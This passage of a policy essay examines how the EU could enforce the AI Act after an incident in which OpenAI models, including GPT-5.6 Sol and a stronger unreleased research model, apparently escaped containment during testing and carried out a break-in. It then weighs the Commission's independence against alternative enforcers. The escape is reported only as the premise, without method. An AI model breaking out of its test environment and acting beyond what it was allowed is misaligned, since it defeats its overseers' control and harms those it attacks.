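OpenAI could argue that its test was internal, that it never meant the model to reach the internet, and that the Act therefore did not apply. It has said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it never released. Several lawyers think this kind of testing is outside the Commission's powers.

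The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This interpretation is plausible if the company uses an unreleased model to write its software or run its research. It is harder to see how testing alone could count.

The Commission could also focus on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may already have been on sale. Faegre Drinker's description of Sol "and a more powerful unreleased model" suggests that Sol had been released, although MLex calls all the models involved unreleased. If Sol was on the EU market, Article 55 required OpenAI to consider the risks from its development, which include poor containment during tests. Bloomberg's sources described a similar failure of risk assessment during internal research. On the known facts, this looks like the Commission's best argument, but it depends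 on Sol's part in the attack, and the stronger model did most of the damage.

Finally, it could treat the escape as real-world testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This approach is attractive as policy but a strained reading of the text, because the exclusion was written for tests that a company chooses to run in the real world.

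Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain soon how it reads the exemption, and would update the law if the exemption turned out to be broad. In November 2025 the Commission promised to prioritise guidance on the research exemptions, but it mentioned medicines and medical devices, not escaped agents. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction, withdrawal or recall. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, therefore overstated the limits when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict a model on the European market and can ultimately only fine. He is right that such a measure would achieve little against a model that anyone can still get online.

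The same exemption would apply to a national supervisor or an independent agency. But its interpretation matters for the choice between them, because a supervisor that adopts a bold interpretation has to defend it in court, under US government scrutiny, against two of the richest companies in the world.

### Can the Commission be independent of itself?

The treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, so on paper the Commission is more independent than many national ministries and agencies. Doubts about its independence arise because it also negotiates trade agreements, subsidises European AI and proposes the laws it later enforces, and because the 27 commissioners decide on fines as a college.

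The conflict between supervising AI companies and promoting them is visible in routine work. Uuk reports that the November 2026 AI Board meeting covered market surveillance, the growth of European AI companies and the plans of a special envoy for industrial AI. The AI Office has both innovation and safety staff. This helps officials understand the companies, but it also means that their superiors want those companies to succeed.

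American pressure is the more serious worry. In early September 2025 the Commission postponed a planned fine on Google's advertising business, reportedly because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected while the EU was settling a tariff dispute with Washington. Within days it fined Google €2.95 billion anyway, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

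These episodes support both sides. A trade commissioner was able to delay a competition decision, which should not happen, but the Commission still took the decision and put up with the threats that followed. However, delays and mild requests are harder to detect than a dropped fine, and nobody outside the Commission can know how many cases it never opened.

The conflict is unusually direct in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk's summary of a November Financial Times article, Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening with the new Congress, and Virkkunen was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen also oversees the AI Office, so the commissioner who wants an agreement with the United States will help decide whether to investigate two of its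 leading AI companies. The temptation to go easy on them is real and not merely corrupt, because the agreement might make Europe safer than any fine would.

### Proposals for a separate enforcer

In its June 2023 version of the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, similar to an agency. The office would mainly have coordinated national authorities and monitored the makers of large models, not fined them. The final compromise put the office inside the Commission, with more power over models but less independence.

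*The DSA Draft: Ambitious Rules, Weak Enforcement Mechanisms* (2021), by Julian Jaursch of SNV, made a similar argument about platforms, proposing a European agency to supervise the largest ones. An agency could hire specialists outside the Commission's staff structure and publish its findings even when they were diplomatically awkward. A director with a fixed term would also have less reason to drop a case in exchange for a tariff concession.

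EU law limits how much discretion an independent agency can have. In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution may not delegate wide discretionary power to another body. The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban certain kinds of short selling in an emergency, because the law set clear conditions and courts could review the result. ESMA also fines credit rating agencies directly, under legislation that contains a long list of offences and amounts.

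An AI agency could check whether a company had filed its documents on time. Whether the agency could also decide if a company had adequately reduced the risk of losing control of a model is less certain, since Article 55 refers to state-of-the-art methods and does not list specific failures. The legislature could write more precise rules, but for frontier models these go out of date quickly. Alternatively, the agency could investigate and propose a decision that the Commission must adopt or publicly refuse. This would satisfy *Meroni* and make political interference visible, but the Commission would still make the final decision.

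The practical problem with an independent agency is the time it would take to set up. The Commission proposed an EU anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021. The legislature adopted the law in 2024, the authority started work in Frankfurt in 2025, and it will begin supervising selected financial firms directly in 2028. An AI agency proposed in early 2027 would, on the same schedule, start supervising models in about 2034. It would also need to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the AI Office, which could lose staff as soon as they heard it was closing.

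With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, so moving supervision elsewhere would require it to propose giving up its own powers. Parliament can ask for such a proposal but cannot force the Commission to make one.

Formal independence might not be enough either. National representatives sit on the boards of most EU agencies, and their governments would be as sensitive to a tariff on cars or wine as the Commission is. An agency could fine OpenAI, but it could not protect exporters from retaliation, and the governments that vote on its budget would blame it for provoking the dispute.

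The EU could make AI supervision more independent without creating a new agency by following the model of its anti-fraud office, OLAF. OLAF belongs to the Commission, but its director-general may not take instructions about investigations and can sue the Commission for threatening that independence. A supervisory committee of outside experts monitors OLAF. The legislature could amend the AI Act to give the head of the AI Office's safety work similar protection, while keeping the staff and open cases where they are. However, OLAF only investigates and recommends, so under this model the commissioners would still vote on any fine.
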